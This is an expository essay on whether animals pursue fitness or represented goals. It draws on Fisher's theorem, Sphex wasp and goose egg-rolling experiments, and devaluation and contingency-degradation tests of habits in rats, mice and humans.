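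The theorem is correct, but it describes only part of the change. Birch explains that it gives the change that would occur if each allele's average effect stayed fixed while frequencies shifted. In reality the effects usually shift too, and the total change can be negative. At the sickle-cell balance, for example, the two alleles have equal average fitness, so the additive variance is zero and the theorem correctly gives no further change, though individuals' fitness still ranges from 0 to 1.

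Conflict between genes is a different sort of counterexample. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y. According to Okasha, these males make far fewer viable sperm, so the variant does them no good, but it can still spread. Suppose an ordinary male fathers 100 offspring and passes his X to the 50 daughters. A male with the variant might father only 70 offspring, but all of them would be daughters who inherit it.

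In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, the biologist Grafen tries to close the gap between ecologists and geneticists with a project he calls Formal Darwinism. The project links the Price equation to an optimisation program of the kind economists use, which consists of a range of available strategies and a quantity to maximise. He first proved such links in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002). Roughly, every individual has the best available strategy if and only if we should expect no selection on gene frequencies and no available alternative could spread.

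These links describe a population that has reached the optimum, but don't guarantee that any population will reach it. Birch concludes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that the links do not establish a biologically significant principle of maximisation. The sickle-cell case does not contradict Grafen, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could still spread, though such a mutation may not arise for a very long time.

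Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, determined by genetic details, before a final one. At the final stop, no individual could do better by changing only its own strategy. This makes the ecologists' assumption more reasonable over long periods, but conditions may change before evolution reaches that point. If the fish vanished from the lake, the water fleas would keep diving for many generations. Dennett accepts that selection doesn't guarantee an optimum, and wrote that our adaptive mechanisms at best "lag slightly behind reality".

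Birch suggests asking whether the conditions for maximisation held when a particular trait evolved, instead of continuing to search for a universal principle. Ecologists can keep using their models in the meantime. If they calculate the best depth for a water flea, they have a hypothesis worth testing, even if the flea turns out to live at a different depth.

### Executing adaptations

Even if selection brought a trait close to the optimum, it wouldn't follow that the organism was pursuing fitness. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they reason that selection has no access to an individual in a specific situation, so it cannot adjust the individual's behaviour to suit that situation. The individual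 relies on adaptations, traits that earlier selection shaped, whether or not they now help. If our sense of taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

Yudkowsky's main example is again birth control. In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, he notes that sex is pleasurable whether or not it can lead to a child, and that people have no instinctive revulsion towards condoms. A creature that cared only about its genetic contribution would have sex only to reproduce.

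He grants that such a creature is possible in principle. It would not need hunger, because it would eat knowing that starving animals do not reproduce. But it would have to know an enormous amount, and before the twentieth century no human had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives. Seeking immediate rewards, such as the taste of the squirrel's nut, requires no such knowledge, so animals evolved to do that. When our ancestors became able to reason about distant results, they used that ability to get the same rewards.

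The claim that organisms maximise *expected* fitness, with expectations that suit the ancestral world, is a reasonable account of why our desires evolved, but it doesn't describe those desires. A defender of fitness maximisation might compare a couple using contraception to a chess program that loses because it did not search far enough. But a chess program assigns values to positions and compares them, whereas most couples never estimate how many descendants they will have, and many who do estimate it choose to have fewer. If using contraception counts as trying to maximise fitness, it is hard to imagine what behaviour wouldn't.

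### The organism as agent and selection as agent

Biologists often talk as if organisms wanted fitness. They may say, for example, that female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups will die and don't want to waste resources on them. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, defines agential thinking as modelling an entity or process as making a choice to achieve a goal. His definition covers treating an evolved organism, such as the rat, as the agent. It also covers treating natural selection itself as the agent, as when someone says that Mother Nature chose a long neck for the giraffe. Okasha keeps these two practices apart.

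Okasha defends treating only the organism as an agent. In *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, he uses the results about maximisation to argue against treating selection as one. Selection climbs the adaptive landscape only under particular conditions, and even then it usually does not take the steepest route. He adds that Fisher's theorem makes selection an optimising process only in a weak sense.

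Okasha does not suppose that the organism has the goal in its head. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists may explain this by saying that the bees want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. He thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this, and that "want" here refers to the behaviour's evolutionary function. He still finds the language useful because a goal belongs to the whole organism, whereas a function belongs to a single trait. A biologist who says that an organism has a goal is claiming that its traits evolved to serve one overall end. This is mostly true, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes, but a biologist who assumed it about the fly's missing Y-bearing sperm would misunderstand why they are missing.

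In his 1993 reply to critics, Dennett argued that selection and a human engineer differ only in degree, since some engineers habitually adopt whatever design occurs to them. That is true of how engineers come up with designs, but engineers and selection differ decisively in foresight. Even a dull engineer can imagine a bridge collapsing and decide not to build it, whereas selection removes a bad design only after real organisms have had it and left fewer offspring.

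Godfrey-Smith distrusts both practices. In 2009 he called the agential view of evolution "something of a trap", useful in places but hard to stop using. Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith's book gave no examples of biologists whom this way of thinking had misled. Veit agrees that the warning needed such examples and sets out to supply them, arguing that the strong psychological pull of agential thinking is a reason to be wary of it. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg goes much further and denies that purposes exist anywhere, even in human thought.

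Rosenberg's view would erase the difference between a person who plans a meal and a caddis larva that sieves its food, and avoiding a misleading metaphor is not a good enough reason to do that. The metaphor can still mislead researchers in practice. Someone who has read that the mother rat "knows" her pup will die may look for a prediction in her brain, when she might only be reacting to an unusual smell. Experimenters could test this by giving a healthy pup the smell of a malformed one. The evolutionary explanation would be the same however the mother responded.

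## Inherited routines and what their failures show

If a mother rat kills any pup with a certain smell, an experimenter can make her kill a healthy pup by giving it that smell. Failures like this can expose the rule an animal follows. Naturalists have collected such failures since the nineteenth century, and people often cite them as proof that animals do not know what their behaviour is for.

### The goose and the missing egg

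When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, puts her bill over the egg and draws her head back, rolling the egg in. In *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen made this the first example of what ethologists later called a fixed action pattern, a movement typical of a species that runs to its end once triggered. If someone takes the egg away after the goose has begun to pull, she still draws her head all the way back.

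The goose also moves her bill from side to side, because an egg tends to roll off course. These sideways movements depend on what the egg does, so they use negative feedback, like the steering of a homing torpedo. The pull seems to be ballistic, meaning that nothing corrects it once it has started. If the egg slips away, the goose still finishes the pull, but then she sees that the egg is outside the nest and starts again.

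Lorenz believed that such patterns look the same every time, need no outside feedback once triggered, and owe little to experience. George Barlow, in a chapter of *How Animals Communicate*, replied that behaviour is seldom so fixed. For most of the movements he tabulated, the standard deviation of duration was roughly 15 to 35 per cent of the average, though some of that variation came from pooling different individuals. He preferred the term "modal action pattern", which implies only that a movement has a typical form.

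Some of the variation may even help keep the result constant. Pellis, Gray and Cade (2009), in *The Judder of the Cricket*, filmed male crickets shaking their bodies rapidly back and forth during fights, some on a level floor and some on a 30-degree slope. The crickets adjusted their posture to the slope, but the distance and speed of the shake stayed much the same. A goose must make similar adjustments, because it has to bend its neck to reach an egg close to the nest and straighten it to reach a distant one.

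The pull might therefore involve feedback too. In *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration based on the work of psychologist Richard Marken, a person tries to keep a cursor on a target until the program disconnects the mouse. For some time, the person goes on making the movements that would have kept the cursor on target, and so does a simple feedback controller. Perhaps the goose pulls to keep the egg pressing against her bill. If so, when the egg vanished, the pressure would fall to zero and she would keep pulling to restore it. One could test this by changing the egg's resistance in mid-pull and seeing whether she adjusts. On either account, she keeps pulling even when pulling can no longer bring the egg back to the nest.

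### The wasp that started again

The digger wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. In the popular version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

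*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced this version to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did move one wasp's cricket forty times. Fabre also tried the experiment on a second colony of the same species. After two or three repetitions, a wasp there seized her cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. At a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre concluded that the flexible wasps were a minority. He believed that God had created each species with its instincts, and he used his studies of insects to argue against evolution.

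Later observers obtained mixed results as well.

| Observer | Wasp | What happened when the prey was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit forty times; wasps of another colony soon stopped |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | An American *Sphex* | One wasp dragged the prey straight in after about four repeats on two days and seven on another |
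| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats before the wasp changed its behaviour |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | The Peckhams' species | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times and 10 broke out of the loop |

Brockmann's study was the most systematic. She placed the prey in fifteen positions, 2 to 8 centimetres from the entrance, in random order. Besides the 22 wasps in the table, five gave up searching for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. Keijzer is right that endless repetition is not standard, but the most common single result was to repeat the routine until the experiment ended. Twelve wasps did so, and the experiment could not show how long they would have continued.

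The repeated visit may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps use it to turn round, since they enter the burrow head first and must come out head first to grab the prey. To skip the visit, they would have to learn to turn somewhere else. Parasites might also make another inspection worthwhile. Brockmann thought the routine stops prey from getting stuck, which can easily happen if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

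On sandy slopes, caterpillars slide away from the burrow, so the experiment happens naturally. Teschner watched one wasp fail six times to turn and grab her caterpillar before it slid. The seventh time, the wasp took it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and held it back with her legs while she turned.

The Peckhams' result was easy to find, since H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells included it in *The Science of Life* in 1931. They described Fabre's forty trials and, in the same paragraph, reported that the Peckhams' wasp had eventually dragged its prey straight in. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain, listed that book among his references in 1963. He retold the story but left out the Peckhams and Fabre's name, and he compared the wasp's behaviour to computer subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in *Scientific American*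 in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent. Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years, partly to ask whether human beings might be sphexish too.

Keijzer suggests that the wasp story lasted because it suited people who disagreed about minds. Fabre could use it to separate insects from humans, while Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to argue that human intelligence is mechanical too. Keijzer also cites an experiment in which moving objects that usually seemed alive stopped seeming alive to people who could start them at will. A wasp that an experimenter can restart at will may likewise stop seeming like an agent. Both explanations are hypotheses, but the second gives a reason to be cautious about judging agency by intuition.

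### Cues that used to be reliable

Animals can also fail outside experiments. In an evolutionary trap, a cue that once led animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one, usually because people have changed the animals' environment.

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with small bumps, rather like a female's wing cases. Sea turtle hatchlings usually emerge at night and crawl towards the brighter horizon, which on a dark beach is normally the one over the sea. Beside a lit road, the same response can take them inland.

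Such mistakes are possible because many inherited responses depend on only a few features of a situation. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, called these features sign stimuli. He described how territorial robins attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Male sticklebacks court a crude dummy with a swollen belly like that of a female full of eggs, but show little interest in a real dead stickleback without one. Gulls will try to incubate many rounded objects of almost any size or colour. Beetles evolved before there were bottles, and a rough cue was good enough while nothing else on the ground matched it.

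Experience can narrow what triggers an inherited routine. Tinbergen reports that a male cichlid fish raised in isolation would court a silvery ball, whereas males with normal experience never courted a model, however accurate. A misfire may therefore reflect what a particular animal has had the chance to learn rather than the limits of its species.

### Does a misfire show that there is no goal?

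People who cite these cases usually have something like the following argument in mind:

1. In an unusual situation, an animal carries out a routine that does not achieve its end.
2. If the animal had represented that end and had acted because it expected the routine to achieve it, it would have done something else.
3. Therefore, the animal does not represent the end.
4. Therefore, its behaviour in general is not guided by represented ends.

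It can be hard to tell whether a routine has failed, because we first have to know its purpose. A turtle hatchling that reaches a lamp instead of the sea has still reached the light it was steering by. As with the plankton that keep the light around them constant, the function of the behaviour may differ from the animal's target. When a behaviour doesn't fulfil its function, that is therefore evidence only about whether the animal wanted that function fulfilled, and it might have wanted something else.

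An animal guided by a represented end might also have acted the same way because it had a false belief. A hunter who shoots at a decoy wants a duck and thinks he is looking at one. A male beetle that tries to mate with a bottle could in principle expect to mate with a female and mistake the bottle for her. Some misfires even depend on prediction. When someone lifts a milk carton that turns out to be empty, it flies up because the person expected it to be heavy.

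To rule out a false belief, we would need to show that the animal had detected the change and could have done something better. The goose is a fairly good case, because the egg's disappearance changes what she feels at her bill and she could stop. The beetle is a weaker case, because he may be unable to tell a bottle from a female. A wasp that has to go inside to turn round may detect that her cricket has moved but have no better method available.

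Even then, the animal might have a representation of the end that doesn't control this particular movement. People who press a light switch during a power cut they know about, or drive towards work when they meant to go to the shops, still know what they wanted. Humans also have inherited routines. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list yawning, smiling and frowning as human fixed action patterns. A person who yawns during a job interview may still have a goal and have planned carefully how to reach it.

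The weakest step is the inference from one routine to the whole animal. *Ammophila adriaansei*, the wasp that repeated its visit up to twenty times for Baerends, looks after several nests at once. A female first inspects a nest without bringing food, then later supplies it with caterpillars. Baerends and his wife built plaster nests so that they could change what the wasp found inside. She adjusted the amount of food she brought to the size of the larva and the number of caterpillars left, and a single inspection could affect her behaviour for the rest of that day and even the next. This doesn't prove foresight, because she could do it by remembering each nest and following a rule such as "bring more if little is left", but it is an ability that her repeated visits to the burrow gave no sign of.

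If an animal keeps repeating a step after detecting that the step is failing, and it has a better action available, then a prediction of success probably doesn't control that step. This conclusion doesn't extend to other steps in the same routine or to the rest of the animal's behaviour.

### Flexible control in insects

Experiments on other insects also count against treating them as bundles of fixed routines. In *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, Baran, Obidziński and Hohol (2025) review evidence that insects can hold back automatic responses, switch between rules and keep information in mind, abilities that psychologists call executive functions in people.

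Stressed crickets tend to stay close to walls. In one set of experiments, researchers put crickets in an arena with an unpleasantly hot floor and a single cool spot, which the crickets could find only by leaving the walls. Over repeated trials, they followed the walls less and found the spot more efficiently. Honeybees can also learn to extend their stings in response to floral scents that normally attract them when researchers pair those scents with something harmful.

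Other tasks require a bee to respond to more than the stimulus in front of it. Honeybees can learn that the same odour has opposite consequences depending on which antenna detects it. They can remember a sample for about five seconds and then choose an option that matches it, or one that doesn't, depending on their training. Bumblebees trained to choose by comparing stimuli later switched to the simpler rule of repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and changing one that had not.

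In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to move a ball to a target for a reward, and let other bees watch a demonstrator that always used the ball farthest from the target. The observers tended to use the nearest ball instead, even if it was a different colour. They had not simply copied the movements they saw, though they might have combined an interest in balls near the target with trial and error.

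Baran and colleagues warn that behaviour that looks flexible can still come from specialised routines. They suggest looking for signs that an insect is exerting control, such as slower responses when accuracy matters more, or worse performance when two rules conflict. Such tests could show that a bee restrains one response in favour of another, but not whether it does so because it predicts what each response will bring. Past rewards could have strengthened the winning response without giving the bee any knowledge of the reward itself.

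## Habits and actions chosen for their outcome

When a hungry rat presses a lever and a food pellet drops into a tray, the rat soon presses more often. The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes, proposed a law of effect that can explain this without the natural assumption that the rat presses to get the pellet. According to this law, a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and the response the animal has just made in it, so the same situation becomes more likely to trigger that response. On this account, the rat needs no memory of the pellet to keep pressing. Reward acts on an animal's responses much as natural selection acts on inherited variants, making some more common because of what they led to in the past.

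Edward Tolman thought that rats learn something more useful: that pressing produces pellets. The two theories predict different behaviour when conditions change (Drummond and Niv, 2020). If Tolman was right, a rat should press less once it stops wanting pellets or once pressing stops producing them, whereas on Thorndike's theory it should keep pressing until new results weaken the connection.

Learning theorists now think each man was right about some behaviour. They call a response a habit if it fits Thorndike's account and a goal-directed action if it fits Tolman's. Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist at Cambridge, and his colleagues proposed the two-part definition of goal-directed action. Outcome devaluation tests one part, whether the response depends on the present value of its outcome, and contingency degradation tests the other, whether the response depends on the causal link between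 it and the outcome.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, let hungry rats earn one kind of food by pressing a lever and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. They then gave the experimental rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the control rats an aversion to the other food. All the rats were later allowed to press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the controls.

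The controls had also learned to dislike a food from the experiment, so a general loss of appetite cannot easily explain the difference. A later test, in which the rats could relearn the task, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The rats get no food during the test because the spoiled food could itself reduce pressing. Each press that delivered it would have an unpleasant result, and by the law of effect this would weaken the response, even in a rat with no idea what the lever produced. Without food, pressing fades in both groups, and neither group has a worse experience of pressing than the other. To press less than the controls, the experimental rats must combine two facts they learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is now repellent.

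Another way to devalue a food is to let the animal eat its fill of it just before the test. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a version in which rats press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After eating a lot of one food, the rats mostly choose the action that used to produce the other. If they were merely full or tired, they would do less of both.

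In 1982, Adams used the aversion method to test whether the amount of practice matters. He devalued the food pellets after some rats had earned 100 of them and others had earned 500. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) recounts that the moderately trained rats then pressed the lever less, whereas the overtrained rats kept pressing for food they now disliked. This became the standard evidence that repetition can turn a goal-directed action into a habit.

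### Breaking the link

In a contingency degradation test, the food keeps its value but the action stops making a difference to whether it arrives. Psychologists measure the difference an action makes as

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | no action).

Suppose that a press produces a pellet 5 per cent of the time and that no pellets arrive otherwise, so Δ*P* is 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets, with the same 5 per cent chance in any second without a press, and Δ*P* falls to zero. Rats press less, which suggests that they had learned what their pressing caused. On a simple reading of the law of effect, pressing should still be strengthened, because pellets follow presses as often as before. Free food can also reduce pressing by filling a rat up and drawing it towards the tray, so a good experiment needs a comparison group that gets just as much free food of another kind.

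An omission test goes further and makes Δ*P* negative, so the animal gets more by not responding. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, ran a similar test on 40 hungry chicks, starting when they were about four days old. He put each chick in a narrow runway with a familiar food cup that moved whenever the chick did. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick started at distance *d* from the cup and walked a distance *x* towards it, the gap grew to *d* − *x* + 2*x* = *d* + *x*. If it walked the same distance away from the cup, the gap shrank to *d* − *x*, so it could reach the food only by walking away from it.

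For the control chicks, the cup moved away half as far as the chick walked, so they could reach it by walking twice the original distance towards it. Each chick had a hundred one-minute trials over ten days. For half of each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, everything the chick could see around it moved with the cup.

| What moved | Success when it moved half as far as the chick | Success when it moved twice as far |
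|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and all visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

The unsuccessful chicks chased the cup eagerly, some so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched off the apparatus at the end, all four groups reached the food in at least 96 per cent of trials.

Hershberger had predicted this from the theory that animals act by negative feedback. In his view, a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and its legs move automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. Once the apparatus reversed the feedback, each movement increased that difference.

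One chick, No. 3, whose whole surroundings moved, did find a solution. It learned to hold its head high and sidestep along the runway until it was opposite a piece of glitter tape above the cup, then lower its head and eat. It succeeded in all but 6 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away like the others, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. This chick could learn a movement that led to the food, but it could not learn to walk away from the cup while looking at it.

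### Beliefs and desires

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued that these tests can show when an animal's action should be explained by its beliefs and desires. If a rat presses because it believes that pressing gives it access to food and it desires food, changing either the belief or the desire should change how much it presses. The action must therefore be sensitive to both the causal link and the outcome's value. Hershberger's chicks kept approaching the cup even though this drove it away, so Heyes and Dickinson denied that the chicks approached because they believed it would get them food. Hershberger was willing to speak of a chick's intention, but he meant only that the chick was trying to bring about a certain view of the cup.

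The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks reached the food in about 30 per cent of trials, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, answered with data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual stimulus that reliably signalled food. They then made any peck cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, but the stimulus was then followed by food again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it led the bird to peck again.

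The pigeon may have been drawn to whatever signalled food, and the chicks to the sight of the cup. That would be Pavlovian behaviour, which depends on what a stimulus predicts rather than on what the response achieves. Some chicks behaved rather like the pigeon. When only the cup moved, they first learned to walk to the place where it would meet them, but then began to turn towards it too soon and got worse. Heyes and Dickinson's answer is convincing for pecking and approach.

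Allen and Bekoff also objected that no experiment can test a belief in isolation, because a defender can always revise some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accepted this and gave an example of how a test can mislead. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that rats that were thirsty instead of hungry worked harder for sugar water than for dry pellets only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. *Animal emotion* describes a similar result from Balleine, who trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them. Making them hungry did not make them press more in a test without food, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. A rat apparently has to learn what a food is worth to it in each bodily state. A rat that fails a devaluation test may therefore know what the lever produces but not that the food's value has changed.

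Allen and Bekoff also suggested that a mental state might have content even if it does not lead to rational action. Perhaps a predator's search image or a bee's map of its surroundings represents something without producing behaviour that passes the tests. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone would find out, since unthinking behaviour can also look rational in an animal's normal surroundings. This is a good reason not to credit an animal with beliefs just because its behaviour is well adapted. Defenders of theories of agency based on belief and desire need evidence from tests like these to apply those theories to animals.

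### Stored values and computed values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, described habits and goal-directed actions in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In model-free control, an animal stores a value *Q* for each action and adjusts it after each result:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the worth of the reward just received, and *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The stored value *Q* rises if the result is better than *Q* and falls if it is worse. *Q* does not indicate whether the reward was sugar, water or a mate.

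In model-based control, the animal works out the value when it needs it:

*V*(press) = *P*(pellet | press) × *U*(pellet)

*P* is the probability that a press will produce a pellet, and *U* is what a pellet is now worth. If an action could have several outcomes, the animal would multiply *P* by *U* for each outcome and add the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, which Yudkowsky's consequentialist maximises.

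Suppose every press produces a pellet worth 1, *α* is 0.1 and *Q* starts at 0. After *n* presses, *Q* is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.99 after 50. The experimenter then pairs pellets with illness away from the lever, which reduces a pellet's worth to 0. *V* immediately becomes 1 × 0 = 0. *Q* stays at 0.99, because the rule updates *Q* only after a press, and the rat has not pressed the lever since.

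No pellets arrive during the test, so *r* is 0 and each press multiplies *Q* by 0.9. If a model-based rat uses the same rule to learn that presses no longer produce pellets, its *P* falls equally fast.

| | Stored value, pellets spoiled | Stored value, control | Computed value, pellets spoiled | Computed value, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Start of the test | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
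| After 5 presses without food | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |

The stored values are the same in both groups because all the rats have had the same results from pressing, in training and in testing. If the lever had delivered pellets during the test, *Q* would have fallen in rats with an aversion and stayed high in the controls, so the groups would have differed even if the rats were using only stored values. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses a value of −1 for poisoned food, which would bring the computed value below zero. This is probably more realistic than using zero, since a sickening pellet is worse than none.

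Contingency degradation distinguishes the two kinds of control less clearly than a devaluation test without food, because it delivers free food, which gives the animal new experience. If a model-free rat also stored a value for waiting, that value would rise as free pellets arrived, until pressing had no advantage. The rat could therefore gradually come to press less without a model of what pressing causes.

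*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that looking up a stored value takes little computation, but the value can't change until the animal experiences the new results. Computing values from a model takes more computation but lets the animal adjust at once. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever system is likely to be more accurate at the time. Early in training, stored values are based on few results, and a model makes better use of those results. After long training in a stable situation, the stored values are reliable, so habit can control behaviour.

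### How much practice makes a habit?

Even extensive practice does not always turn an action into a habit. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) report this in the title of their paper, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) describe a classic experiment in which rats learned two actions for two foods. Even after extensive training, spoiling one food selectively reduced the action that had produced it. The rats did not stop altogether, and some researchers took the remaining responses as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath reply that the rats may have been checking whether the action still produced nothing, or may not have come to dislike the food completely.

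In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) describes an experiment in which his group trained rats to press a lever only during a 30-second tone, when presses earned food at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the group devalued the food, so pressing had not become a habit. In other experiments, in which rats could press throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses were enough to create one.

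The important difference was how predictable the food was. With this schedule, about half the tones ended without food. When Bouton's group arranged for rats to earn food during every tone, but kept the total number of rewarded presses equal, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing when its result becomes predictable. Predictability can't be the full explanation, because when the signal was a lever sliding into the cage instead of a tone, rats formed habits whether or not food was certain.

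Dickinson had proposed another explanation, based on how closely the rate of pressing and the rate of reward vary together. A rat that gets food after every tenth press can double its food by pressing twice as fast, but it gains very little from pressing faster if food becomes available only every 30 seconds or so. Rats do form habits sooner on time-based schedules, but Bouton notes that few experiments have tested whether a weak correlation between pressing and reward is why habits develop with practice.

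Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found that practice did matter. They held the mice's heads still so that researchers could later watch the same brain cells as a habit formed. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink on a time-based schedule, and after initial training, they spent either two or seven more days on its final stage. Each of the 27 mice then had two ten-minute tests in which the lever produced nothing. Before one test, the mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had earned, and before the other test, as much as it liked of the other flavour. Mice with two extra days of training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour than after filling up on the other, but those with seven pressed about equally in both tests.

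The mice also took an omission test in which the drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more and so received fewer drinks.

Manusky and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 39 mice and used a drug in some of them to quiet the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier experiments had linked to habits. Overtrained mice with a quieted striatum pressed less for the devalued flavour, as if they had trained for only two days. They could not have learned during this test that the lever produced that flavour, so they must have known it already. Bouton reaches a similar conclusion from rats, which can become sensitive to devaluation again after a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward. An overtrained animal that fails the devaluation test may therefore still know what its action produces, even though this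 knowledge is not controlling the action.

Animals can also use knowledge of an outcome regardless of its value. Eder and Dignath describe rats that learned which signals came before sugar and which came before pellets, and separately learned to get each food by pulling a chain or pressing a lever. A signal for one food made them work harder at the action that earned it, although they had never performed that action with the signal present, so the signal must have brought that food to mind. When the experimenters spoiled one of the foods, its signal still boosted the action, even though the rats now worked less for that food in general. This boost fits neither Thorndike's account nor Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action.

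### The trouble with finding habits in people

Psychologists have struggled to produce habits in people in the laboratory. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a rare success. Their volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until it lost its appeal. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days did not. Three later studies failed to replicate the effect of extra training. In two of them, most people did not adjust their pressing even after a single day, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits very quickly.

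Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later or because they thought that earning more counted as doing well. The researchers therefore replaced snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Of the 107 people in their analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Extra training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped pressing for the devalued outcome. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who continued, and some had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the two earlier studies showed the same pattern.

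A volunteer who presses for a snack to take home is acting for an outcome but looks like someone acting out of habit. Animal studies face the same problem, since Eder and Dignath point out that a rat can refuse a food before it has learned to dislike it fully. Manusky and colleagues' mice might also have kept some appetite for the earned flavour, but this doesn't easily explain their results, because the same amount of free drinking changed the behaviour of mice with less training and of overtrained mice with a quieted striatum.

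In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used the other test in three preregistered experiments. In the first, 50 students learned to press a key when they saw a certain shape. If they pressed in a given second, they had a 60 per cent chance of a reward, and otherwise none, so Δ*P* was 0.6. They practised with one shape in 24 two-minute blocks and with another in 6. On the third day, the chance of a reward without pressing rose to 90 per cent, which made Δ*P* −0.3. Their pressing fell from about 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second for the overtrained shape, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The data were about seven times more likely if the extra practice made no difference than if it made the students less flexible. The other two experiments found no effect of overtraining either.

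These results make it risky to assume that what Adams found in rats holds for people, but they do not show that people lack habits. Three days is short compared with years of locking the same front door, and the instructions told the students that rewards could come without a press. Because rewards kept arriving during the test, the students could also have adjusted by trial and error. Other experiments have detected habits by making people respond too fast to think, and the same people chose correctly when they had longer.

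### One step ahead

A rat that passes the devaluation test knows what one of its actions produces, and this knowledge affects whether it acts. If the outcome it represents has not happened yet, the rat has foresight, though perhaps only a few seconds of it. The rat may start from the pellet rather than reason forwards from the lever. Mannella and colleagues emphasise this order, in which the thought of a wanted food prompts the action that produces it. On that account, the thought of a spoiled food would no longer prompt the action, and the rat would press less without comparing the results of pressing and not pressing.

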